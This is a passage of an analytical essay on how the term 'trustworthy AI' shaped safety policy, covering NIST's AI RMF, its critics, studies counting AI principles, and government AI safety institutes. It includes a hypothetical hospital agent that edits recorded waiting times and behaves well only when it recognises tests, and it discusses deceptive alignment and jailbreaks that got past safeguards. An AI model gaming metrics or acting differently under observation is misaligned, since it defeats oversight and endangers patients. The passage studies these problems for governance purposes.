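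Next the team measures the model's errors. Suppose the hospital sees 40,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 2,000 take beta blockers. In a trial on old records, the model wrongly ranks 6% of the patients on beta blockers as non-urgent, and 0.5% of everyone else. That makes 120 people in the first group and 190 in the second, or just under 0.8% of all patients. The overall rate looks acceptable, but the error is twelve times as common among patients on beta blockers as among the rest. *Measure*, the part of NIST's Playbook on this function, recommends looking for such pockets of failure as well as averaging across test cases.

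Measure 2.6 is the subcategory on safety. Its text, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reproduces, contains five requirements. The hospital should:

1. evaluate the model regularly for the safety risks from the Map function
2. demonstrate, before deployment, that the model is safe
3. show that the remaining risk does not exceed the hospital's risk tolerance
4. show that the model can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge
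5. use safety metrics that reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and the time it takes to respond to failures

Failing safely could mean the model does not rank a patient who takes beta blockers and alerts a nurse instead. The response time would be how long staff take to notice and correct a wrong ranking.

"Demonstrate" sets a stronger requirement here than the wording for privacy, where an organisation only has to examine and document the risk, or for fairness, where it has to evaluate the system and document the results. Among the seven characteristics, only validity and reliability must also be demonstrated. NIST's second draft referred to a "deployed product", which could have allowed testing to wait until after release. UC Berkeley asked for "the product to be deployed", and the final text has "the AI system to be deployed".

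The third requirement depends on a number that NIST does not supply, because the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says an organisation should follow the laws and professional rules of its field where they exist, and define a reasonable tolerance itself where they do not. It should record the tolerance (Map 1.5), and its executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3). If no medical rule applies, the hospital's executives therefore decide whether 6% is acceptable. The 2019 plan left this decision to "system owners and users", so the main advance is that the organisation should now record the tolerance it chooses.

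Patients have less say. The hospital should give them a way to report problems and appeal results (Measure 3.3). It should also consult affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" (Measure 1.3), so whether it consults them depends partly on how much risk it is willing to accept.

In the Manage function, the hospital decides whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1) and how to respond to each important risk (Manage 1.3). It can mitigate a risk, for instance by having a nurse rank every patient on beta blockers. It can also avoid the risk by not using the model, transfer it through insurance or a contract, or accept it. In the Playbook, NIST suggests prioritizing risks involving physical safety, but it lists legal liabilities and regulatory compliance in the same sentence.

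By the end, the hospital should have a file roughly like this:

| Subcategory | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | The risk tolerance, e.g. the model may wrongly rank no more than 1% of any patient group as non-urgent |
| Map 2.2 | A statement that the training data included few patients on beta blockers |
| Measure 1.1 | Any risks that the team could not or would not measure |
| Measure 2.1 | The test records, metrics and tools |
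| Measure 2.6 | Evidence that the model is safe within the tolerance and can fail safely |
| Manage 1.1 | The decision to use the model or not |
| Manage 1.4 | The remaining risk to the people who use the model |
| Manage 4.3 | Errors and incidents after deployment, and the hospital's response |

This file is the best evidence for the view that the language of trustworthiness made it possible to administer safety. If a patient on beta blockers died in the waiting room, an investigator could learn from the file whether the hospital had known about the problem, what it had decided and who had decided it. No document from 2019 would have produced such a record. The file might also matter in court. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) expected in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that courts and insurers might treat reasonable use of the framework as part of due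 care, although NIST cannot require its use.

But a complete file does not make the model safe. A hospital that tolerates an error rate of 6% can satisfy Measure 2.6 as fully as one that tolerates only 1%. The framework also has no system of conformity assessment. Independent assessors or the organisation's own experts may review the work, provided the internal experts did not build the AI system.

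### A system that behaves well only under test

Now suppose the hospital also installs an AI agent to manage its beds, and the supplier trained the agent to keep recorded waiting times short. The agent has learned that it can change the recorded arrival times. It has also learned not to do this during tests, which it recognises by the patients' invented names, and all its test results are excellent.

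Volkswagen had earlier designed diesel cars to behave like this. In 2015 it admitted that their software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during a test.

The difficulty is partly statistical. If a team draws n test cases at random from the cases a system will meet in real use, and sees no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.1%. But the rule assumes that the system treats a case the same way in testing as in real use. When a system can recognise a test, the results are evidence only of its failure rate in tests, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind would not fix this.

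The triage model is much easier to deal with because the hospital can fix its unrepresentative test by adding more patients on beta blockers. To fix the agent's test, the team would have to remove every cue the agent uses to recognise a test, and the team does not know what those cues are.

NIST came close to addressing this problem. It noted that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use, and that people can game a metric. Measure 2.3 calls for testing in conditions similar to deployment, and Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring the system in production. But NIST wrote as if differences between testing and use came from the setting. None of the 72 subcategories calls for checking whether the system can distinguish testing from use.

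Monitoring is the most useful of these provisions. Outside researchers exposed the excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars by measuring exhaust on the road. They could do so because they had their own instruments and because the harm built up gradually. Monitoring will miss the problem if the hospital's only record of waiting times is the one the agent edits, and it will come too late if the first failure in real use is a disaster.

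In an appendix to the framework, NIST acknowledged ways in which AI is riskier than ordinary software, including the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail and an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures". In comments on the second draft, the Federation of American Scientists likewise wrote of "the inadequacy of current methods" for measuring and managing AI risks.

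Under the framework, an organisation facing a risk that nobody can measure should document that it has not measured the risk (Measure 1.1) and consider ways of tracking it (Measure 3.2). This record warns readers about the gap, but it does not settle whether to deploy the system. NIST correctly wrote that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low, but that leaves the burden of proof with nobody. A strict reader could conclude that a system nobody can show to be safe fails Measure 2.6 and should not be used, while a more relaxed reader could note the gap, declare the remaining risk tolerable and deploy the system. The wording of Measure 2.6 favours the strict reading, but no outside body enforces it.

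### The clause on stopping development

In the framework's introductory part, NIST wrote that where a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST's examples were cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". This is the framework's strongest sentence about safety, and the 2019 documents contain nothing comparable. The sentence also applies to development, so an organisation cannot comply just by keeping a dangerous system in the laboratory.

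NIST changed the sentence late in the drafting. In the second draft, the pause applied to some cases in which a system "presents the highest risk" and lasted until the organisation had sufficiently "mitigated" the risks. UC Berkeley urged NIST to keep the passage, pointing out that NIST's existing guide to assessing information security risks already used the term "catastrophic adverse effect". NIST kept the passage but replaced "the highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels" and "mitigated" with "managed".

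Both changes give the organisation more discretion. Its own risk tolerance at least partly determines which risks are unacceptable. Manage 1.3 also includes accepting a risk among the possible responses, so on a literal reading a company could end the pause simply by accepting the risk. NIST is very unlikely to have meant this, since it gives catastrophic risk as an example of unacceptable risk. But it did not define "catastrophic" or say who should decide that such a risk is present.

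The sentence is also easy to miss because it is not among the 72 subcategories, the part a compliance team would turn into a spreadsheet. The nearest equivalents there, neither of which mentions catastrophe, are Manage 1.1, the decision on whether to proceed, and Manage 2.4, which calls for a way to deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use.

### Guidance on catastrophic risk

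Barrett and three colleagues at Berkeley, who also signed the letter to NIST, had tried to fill this gap while NIST was still drafting. In a 2021 concept paper, NIST had mentioned catastrophic risks to society and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment here means that a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals. But NIST wanted guidance that organisations could act on and had limited resources for writing it, so Barrett and colleagues wrote some in pieces small enough for NIST to paste in.

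To be included, guidance had to be clear, compatible with existing standards, not unreasonably expensive, and measurable "or at least documentable". The last criterion is a sensible but partial answer to the measurement problem, because an auditor can check whether a company followed a particular practice even if nobody can measure the risk.

Their main addition was to a scale for rating impacts. NIST's guide to information security risks already had one, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Barrett and colleagues kept the levels and added a list of factors that could make the consequences severe or catastrophic for society:

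- failures that could occur together across critical infrastructure or essential services
- harms that accumulate or compound across society, such as the same bias affecting a large part of the population
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the original purpose
- large harms from mis-specified goals

The first factor changes the hospital example. A single hospital would assess the triage model's effect on its own patients. If most of the country's hospitals bought the same model, patients on beta blockers would be at risk in all of them, and no hospital's own assessment would show the total risk. Barrett and colleagues also told assessors not to ignore extreme or novel scenarios, or ones whose probability they could not yet measure.

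The last factor brings the problem of wrong objectives back into the procedure. Barrett and colleagues proposed including practices for specifying objectives under NIST's "safe" characteristic. Teams would ask what objective the system has been given and what perverse behaviour it could encourage, a question borrowed from other researchers. If a robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, a few minutes on this question would probably reveal that it could switch off its camera or hide rubbish under the rug. In this case the list helped, because "safe" gave researchers a recognised place to put a problem that NIST had not written about.

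Barrett and colleagues thought other ideas needed more work, and proposed them for a later supplement on the few most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers might increase the computing power used in training by no more than three times from one model to the next, and test thoroughly at each step. Before training begins, they might install a way to shut down the data centre. They might also set limits on what they are willing to build, ruling out, for example, an agent that could cause physical harm and has a substantial chance of a mis-specified objective that its developers cannot adequately prevent or detect.

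They wrote that one cause of such an undetectable flaw is deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong goal behaves as its developers want during training so that they will not correct it. This is a more serious version of the bed-management agent. Barrett and colleagues had no test for it either, and warned that dangerous capabilities in advanced systems might be difficult or impossible to detect. They instead proposed a rule against building the system. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which NIST had not clearly done. But someone must still judge whether the chance of deception is "substantial", and developers who want to go ahead have a reason to judge that it isn't.

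NIST accepted several of the Berkeley group's smaller suggestions. Besides the change to Measure 2.6, it added "abuse or misuse" to its discussion of security and used the group's sentence about tracking emergent risks almost word for word. It was less willing to widen the range of risks that organisations must deal with. The second draft called for measuring and responding to only "the most significant risks", and the group wanted this to cover all the risks an organisation had identified. In the final text, measurement starts with the most significant risks, and organisations still plan responses only for those they consider a high priority.

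The framework's 72 subcategories omit the catastrophic-risk factors, the question about objectives and the limits on what to build. NIST allowed for "cross-sectoral profiles", supplements that could cover technologies such as large language models, but included none in January 2023. Barrett and colleagues observed in their February revision that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They also marked which subcategories their suggestions would fit, so an organisation can use the extended impact scale under Map 5.1.

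## Arguments that the term weakened safety, and the evidence, 2018 to 2025

"Trustworthy AI" had critics from the start. Most were philosophers or lawyers writing about European policy, and few focused mainly on accidents. Their arguments are still relevant to AI safety because the European and American documents share a vocabulary and include safety in similar lists.

### A marketing term

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. He attacked the guidelines in a newspaper as soon as they came out in April 2019. According to excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company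 more effective at behaving unethically. Metzinger concluded that the phrase was about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

Metzinger's best evidence came from the drafting. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group for *No red lines*. Of its 52 experts, 23 came from companies and three from industry lobbies, while only four specialized in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They proposed prohibiting research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and AI systems that hide what they are, among other things. Industry representatives pushed to delete the term, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

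Metzinger and others wrote a section for the guidelines on the long-term risk that AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but didn't want to ignore it. Two other members of the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group cut it to a footnote, where it wrote that some members see such long-term risks and many others consider them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, having worked with him on text that the group did not use.

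People clearly removed safety material from a document on trustworthy AI in this case, but that only partly supports Metzinger's explanation. The members whom Klöver and Fanta name as threatening to leave were ethicists, who would probably have objected to the section under any title. The broad term may still have contributed, because it brought together 52 people with different concerns, and a few determined members could block almost anything in a group that needed agreement.

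Metzinger himself also defended the guidelines. In 2019 he called them the best in the world on the subject and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. In 2021 he told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that ethical technology might give Europe a selling point if people could not trust American and Chinese technology. A term can serve both marketing and safety, as it does when a car maker advertises its crash test results, but only if somebody runs the tests. In 2019 nobody had an equivalent of crash tests for AI.

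### A term without fixed content

A second complaint is that "trustworthy AI" can mean whatever its user wants. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, agree that the meaning is open but think the openness has a purpose. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau for a word that people keep vague so that groups who disagree can campaign together. "Sustainability", for example, appeals both to people who want green economic growth and to people who want less growth.

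The European guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Stamboliev and Christiaens match these parts to lawyers, ethicists and industry engineers, and say each group can find its own demands in the phrase. They argue that the phrase's vagueness made a coalition possible, which prepared the way for binding law.

They also argue that industry leads this coalition. The guidelines treat ethics like a fire extinguisher, for use after companies have innovated. The expert group discussed conflicts between ethical principles, but not conflicts between ethics and profit. For example, when Amazon's hiring software turned out to be biased against women, fairness conflicted with the wish to screen applicants cheaply. The checklist in the guidelines also includes questions that only a manager at an AI company could answer, such as whether "you" assessed "your data sets".

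Oddly, their argument implies that safety should have done better than the more purely ethical demands if industry's reading prevailed, because the guidelines pair safety with technical robustness, which was industry's concern within the coalition. The danger would be that safety was reduced to what engineers already knew how to test.

Stamboliev and Christiaens studied only the European guidelines, and their charge that "trustworthy" is an empty term fits some American documents better than others. A term has little content if no system can fail to meet it. By that test, "trustworthy" was nearly empty in NIST's 2019 plan, which defined none of the attributes of trustworthiness, so nobody could have used the plan to show that a system was untrustworthy. The term had more content in the 2023 AI RMF, which recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's safety, so an organisation that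 cannot do this has not followed the framework.

### Machines as objects of trust

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, objected to the word "trust" before any government adopted it. In *AI & Global Governance* (Bryson, 2018), she described trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes another's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She argued that AI is a set of techniques for building software and has no human peers, so nobody can really trust it. In *Posts in 2018* (Bryson, 2018), she proposed making trust unnecessary by building AI so that people can find out who is at fault. She later added, in *two minute statement on just ai* (Bryson, 2021), that people cannot enforce responsibility against a machine, because a designer can easily make one that ignores any penalty.

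Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, worked the argument out in more detail. When one person trusts another to do something, the first has confidence in the second, thinks the second competent, and is vulnerable if things go wrong. AI can meet all three conditions. Accounts of trust differ over what else it needs:

| Account of trust | Why one party expects the other to act | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
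| Rational | A prediction, usually from past behaviour | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | The other party's goodwill | AI fails, because it does not care about anyone |
| Normative | The other party's commitment to do what it ought to | AI fails, because it cannot be morally responsible |

Ryan uses betrayal to distinguish trust from reliance. People are disappointed when a lift is out of order, but betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. He also borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy.

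The practical worry for safety is that if a self-driving car counts as trustworthy in its own right, its manufacturer may find it easier to blame the car's decisions for a crash. Ryan wants developers and users to stay responsible even when a system acts unexpectedly. He accepts that people can trust the company behind a system, as eBay's users do when they trust the company and rely on its algorithms.

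Some philosophers reply that a looser kind of trust is enough, since people treat some machines almost as social partners. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. A better reply, at least for standards, is that engineers never needed the richer meaning, because they have long used "trustworthy" for a system that people have good reason to rely on. NIST could replace the word with "dependable" in its framework without changing a single safety requirement. The OECD and NIST also assign responsibility to people and organisations rather than to machines, whatever the word suggests to a casual reader.

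*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) reviewed publications on trust in AI and found that the most common object of trust was the technology, but that others were the organisation behind it and the laws and sanctions that keep the organisation in check. These kinds of trust are hard to separate in practice, and people who lose trust in an algorithm may also lose trust in its owner.

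The distinction between trust and reliance is more useful for safety than this dispute over words suggests. The employer behaves well only while he fears the law, so anyone who predicts his behaviour from his record will be wrong once the sanctions go. An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test presents the same problem. With people, the usual remedy is to ask about motives, and the nearest equivalent for a machine is to ask what objective it is pursuing, which past performance alone may not reveal. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and did not extend the argument this way. But it implies that replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable", as some critics want, would leave one of the hardest safety problems unsolved.

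### Trustworthy or acceptably risky

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object to treating "trustworthy" as another word for "acceptably risky". They studied the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks. Providers of high-risk systems had to make sure that any remaining risk was "acceptable", and each system needed a conformity assessment before sale. Developers of many of these systems could choose to do the assessment themselves.

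Whether a risk is "acceptable" is a value judgement, like the hospital's choice of an error rate it would tolerate. A company that wants to sell a system has a financial reason to find its risks acceptable. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about.

Laux and colleagues also object that a system is supposed to earn the label before it goes on the market, because they see trustworthiness as something an institution has to maintain through repeated checks, communication and accountability. They also doubt that the label will produce trust. Studies find that people who trust institutions tend to accept technological risks, but it is unclear whether trust leads to acceptance or the reverse. If trust comes first, a law meant to create trust will work only if people already trust the law.

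The obvious reply is that safety engineering has always accepted some risk. No aircraft is perfectly safe, so officials can't approve any aircraft without setting a threshold for acceptable risk. The OECD's "unreasonable safety risk" and NIST's risk tolerance are both thresholds of this kind. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, which discusses the final law, offers a more specific defence. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so they need a proxy for its trustworthiness, and a risk assessment can provide one. A certification mark then gives them some assurance, and regulators oversee how providers use the mark.

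This defence justifies having a threshold but leaves open who should choose it. Laux and colleagues limited their study to public institutions, where the question matters most because people often cannot refuse their services. Their objection is even stronger against NIST's framework, which no regulator enforces.

### Averaging safety away

None of these critics focused on how safety ranks against the other attributes, although the simplest argument that the term diluted safety concerns that ranking. When a list gives safety no priority, good results on other attributes can hide a bad safety result.

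Suppose an assessor scores an AI system from 0 to 1 on seven attributes. The system gets 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for each of the other six. The mean is

(0.3 + 6 × 0.9) / 7 = 5.7 / 7 ≈ 0.81

The system passes if the 0.8 threshold applies to the mean of its attribute scores, but fails if it applies to each score. This example is hypothetical, since NIST does not prescribe averaging.

The length of the list matters too. With n attributes, safety at 0.3 and the rest at 0.9, the mean is 0.9 − 0.6/n:

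| Attributes on the list | Mean score | Result with a pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | Fail |
| 7 | 0.81 | Pass |
| 13 | 0.85 | Pass |

The system is equally dangerous in all three rows. It passes in the second because the mean includes two more attributes on which it does well, and these dilute the effect of its safety score. A system with perfect scores on six attributes and zero for safety would also pass, with a mean of 0.86.

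Giving safety more weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the original example, the system fails once safety counts for more than a sixth of the total. But if safety counts for half and the other scores are perfect, a system that scores only 0.6 on safety still scores 0.8 overall.

Requiring a system to pass on every attribute avoids averaging the scores, but it doesn't give safety priority. If the threshold is 0.8, a system that scores 0.99 for safety and 0.79 for explainability fails, while one that scores 0.8 for everything passes. Someone who cares most about safety might well prefer the first system. A rule that put safety first would require a system to reach the safety threshold before anyone compared its other qualities.

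The best reply to the objection is that NIST's framework comes close to making safety a condition of deployment, since an organisation should demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it. Another reply is that even without a list of attributes, companies would still weigh safety against cost and speed, neither of which is an attribute of trustworthiness.

The objection is harder to answer when it is about how assessors divide their effort. A team with 140 hours for an assessment and no instructions on priorities may spend 20 hours on each of seven attributes, even if assessing safety would take all 140. Safety can therefore get too little work even when nobody averages the scores.

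### The complaint that "safety" is too narrow

Other researchers worry that the meaning of "AI safety" has become too narrow. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that recent discussion ties the field too closely to existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. They argue that this focus may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

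To show that the field is broader, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. After screening, they kept 383 papers and sorted the risks those papers address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data or corrupted images. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes research on whether an agent will let people correct it and on what happens if it can modify its own code.

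The search terms partly determined this result, because a search for "robust" will find many papers about robustness to noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they missed much of the work that first appears as preprints, at AI companies or on internet forums, where many people discuss the more speculative risks. Their review is good evidence that a large engineering literature on safety exists, but poor evidence of how the whole field divides its effort.

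Their labels can also mislead. The two papers they give as examples of "system misspecification" are about making a trained model forget data and retraining models quickly, though the term sounds like it refers to a robot with the wrong objective.

"AI Safety for Everyone" argues for a broad meaning of safety, continuous with the safety of aircraft and medicines. It warns that tying AI safety to existential risk could lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures. The drafting of the European guidelines offers some support for this concern, because two people committed to AI ethics objected so strongly to a section on long-term risk that they nearly left. A broader idea of safety might have kept them from wanting to leave, though perhaps only if the section was dropped.

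If "AI safety" is defined broadly, a government could fund research on mislabelled images, truthfully report it as AI safety, and spend nothing on research into systems that pursue the wrong goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) separated accidents from privacy, security and fairness to focus on a distinct class of problem. One compromise is to use the term broadly but report spending on each kind of risk separately, so that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones can both see how much is spent on the risks that concern them.

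### Counts of principles

If the language of trustworthiness pushed safety out of policy, many sets of AI principles should omit safety. Several researchers have counted which principles appear in such documents, though the quality of the counts varies. The best-known early review, by Anna Jobin and colleagues in 2019, covered 84 documents and found 11 common principles. Trust was one of them, but it appeared in only 28 of the documents, according to Knowles and colleagues.

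*Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) lists the five main principles from Jobin's review as transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. The list does not name safety, and the closest principle is non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, which could cover anything from a crash test to a general promise to be careful. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues also grouped principles by theme in 2020. Such groupings make long documents easier to compare, but they can make safety harder to see by placing it within a broader category.

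Tidjon and Khomh counted principles in 100 documents from 2017 to 2022 and found safety among the most frequent, along with transparency, fairness and security. Their ranking is rough, because they searched for fragments of words in a spreadsheet and their results are inconsistent. They list South America among the places where safety appears, and later say it is missing there. But the ranking agrees with the earlier count by Toreini and colleagues, in which 28 of 32 documents mentioned safety in some form.

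These counts make it unlikely that safety disappeared from the lists. They cannot show whether it received less emphasis, because a document that mentions safety once counts as much as one with a chapter on it.

A summary can also omit a principle that the original documents contain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The table in CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* has six themes: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It has no row for safety, although safety was among the principles in the American order of December 2020, and CSET gives no reason for the omission. The missing row is weak evidence about the five governments' policies, but an official who read only the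 summary would not learn that the American principles included safety.

### "Safety" in research papers

In CSET's main study, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Probasco, Toney and Curlee examined research instead of policy to find out whether researchers and policymakers mean the same things by the terms in NIST's framework. The title refers to a film character who suspects that another man is using a word without knowing what it means.

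They chose 13 keywords, including safety, privacy, fairness and robustness. They dropped "valid" and "accurate" because these words appear throughout AI research, and added "trust". Then they searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. At least one keyword appeared in 322,209 of them, or 14%. "Safety" was the third most common keyword, after "reliability" and "robustness".

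The 14% is not the share of AI research devoted to trustworthiness, because some papers use the keywords in other senses. Probasco and colleagues examined the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword. In about half of the "safety" papers, the word meant roughly what it means in NIST's framework. The other half were about using AI to make something else safer, for example in construction, medicine or manufacturing. One title was about software that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets. About a third of the 50 "safety" papers dealt with autonomous vehicles, mostly cars. Probasco and colleagues caution that the most cited papers may not represent the rest, so halving the total for safety may not give an accurate count.

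A keyword count can therefore change while the amount of research on the safety of AI stays the same. Suppose 1,000 papers use "safety" in one year and 60% of them are about the safety of AI. Three years later, 2,000 papers use the word, but only 30% are about the safety of AI. The count has doubled, but the number of papers on the safety of AI is still 600. The count can also miss relevant papers, because a paper on reward hacking may not contain any of the 13 keywords.

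The dates also limit what the CSET study can show. The number of papers with these keywords had been growing faster than AI research as a whole, especially since 2016, so the policy documents of 2019 cannot have started the trend. The data end more than a year before NIST published its framework. The study was not designed to show whether the policy term diluted safety research. That would require evidence that safety's share fell after 2019, with the meaning of "safety" held constant, and that the term caused the fall.

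Its figures on conferences come closer. Probasco and colleagues checked how many of 11 leading AI conferences used each term when they invited papers:

| Term | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Accountability | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Fairness | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Privacy | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Safety gained a little ground over these years, while fairness and accountability, which were on the same list, gained far more. This fits a mild version of the dilution claim, but it doesn't show that the list caused the difference. Conference organisers had their own reasons to invite work on fairness, and with only 11 conferences, one or two decisions can change the result. One of the two conferences that mentioned safety in 2023 had just created a track on "Safe and Robust AI". The other, NeurIPS, one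 of the largest in the field, listed safety between privacy and strategic behaviour as an example of the social and economic aspects of machine learning.

In a follow-up study, CSET grouped papers by their citations, which can reveal related work even when the words differ. Privacy, security, transparency, explainability and interpretability were concentrated in fairly few groups, while safety, reliability and robustness were spread widely. CSET took this as further support for the idea that researchers widely study these last three or use them as general measures of a system's quality. The spread may be good for safety, since it suggests that people in many parts of AI at least mention it, but it makes safety harder to fund as a subject. CSET identified 18 groups worth watching for anyone interested in trustworthy AI, and the topics it names include adversarial attacks, algorithmic fairness,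 differential privacy and robotics, but not safety. An official could have used these groups to find privacy researchers to fund quite easily, but would have had to search through work on robots and attacks to find safety researchers.

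## Safety as a separate government task, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test the most capable AI models. Both countries had signed up to the OECD principles in 2019, which put safety under the same heading as robustness and security, and now they were hiring people to work on safety by itself. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name after about nineteen months, but it still tests models. In 2026 other agencies, mostly concerned with national security, wrote a separate testing framework that the government refuses to publish.

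### Why safety got its own institutions

The announcements came around the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could do catastrophic harm if people misuse it or lose control of a system that does not follow human intent. Many of the same governments had attended the G20 meeting of June 2019, where ministers listed the challenges of AI without mentioning safety.

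The technology had changed since 2019. The 2019 lists suit a product with a known purpose. A hospital can test a triage model because it knows what triage involves, but the developer of a general chatbot cannot list everything people will do with it, and no developer would list the worst uses as intended. NIST's framework also leaves testing to the organisation that builds or buys the system, which works badly for some questions. A company can hardly find out alone whether its model gives useful advice on nuclear weapons, because the people best able to grade the answers hold secrets they are not allowed to share with it.

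President Joe Biden signed his main order on AI two days before the summit opened. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". NIST's framework treats safety and security as parts of trustworthiness, so the title is redundant in the same way as the 2019 phrase "reliable, robust, and trustworthy". Unlike the 2019 phrase, however, it mentions safety.

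The first of the order's eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure". The White House cited the AI RMF in its principle on equity and civil rights but not in this one, which suggests that officials thought of the framework mainly as a tool against discrimination and similar harms. Later in the order, under the heading of safety, the White House did ask NIST for a companion to the framework that covers generative AI.

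The order's most important idea for safety is the "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general-purpose model that is very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to become so. The definition gives three examples of what such a model might do:

- make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
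- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- permit the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example is close to deceptive alignment, which Barrett and colleagues had worried about in 2022 and which NIST's 72 subcategories do not mention. The definition depends on what a model can do, so a capable model meets it even if its developer has added safeguards for users to the version on sale.

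Biden's order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, had the same deadline to develop tools to detect nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats in a model's output. Because these tools also had to handle "near-term extrapolations" of existing systems, officials had to speculate about some harms that had not happened yet. Michael Kratsios had warned in 2019 against too much speculation of this kind. The order also required companies that trained the largest models to report their red-team test results to the government.

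The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November and placed it inside NIST. This made sense because the order's first principle called for "repeatable, and standardized evaluations" and NIST is the government's measurement agency. OpenAI had asked for an AI safety testbed at NIST in 2019. But NIST is not a regulator, so the institute could not demand access to a model or stop a release. On 2 November, NIST announced in the Federal Register a consortium of companies, universities and other bodies that would help develop guidelines and measurements.

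### What the institute tested

The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published test results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published results for OpenAI's o1. The testers measured how well the models could hack, handle biological research that could be misused, write software and do AI research. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and publicly known methods mostly worked on the version that the American institute tested.

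All of this could fit under "safe" or "secure and resilient", two of NIST's seven characteristics. But a company could work through the whole framework without asking whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen, because NIST never named the capabilities to look for.

More fundamentally, the lists cover attributes that buyers want more of, such as accuracy, while the tests measure dangerous capabilities, which the public may want less of. The same property can be both. If one chatbot gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent and another gets the chemistry wrong, the first is more "valid and reliable" in NIST's terms, but also more dangerous. An assessor who averaged the attributes would give it a higher score for the accuracy that makes it dangerous.

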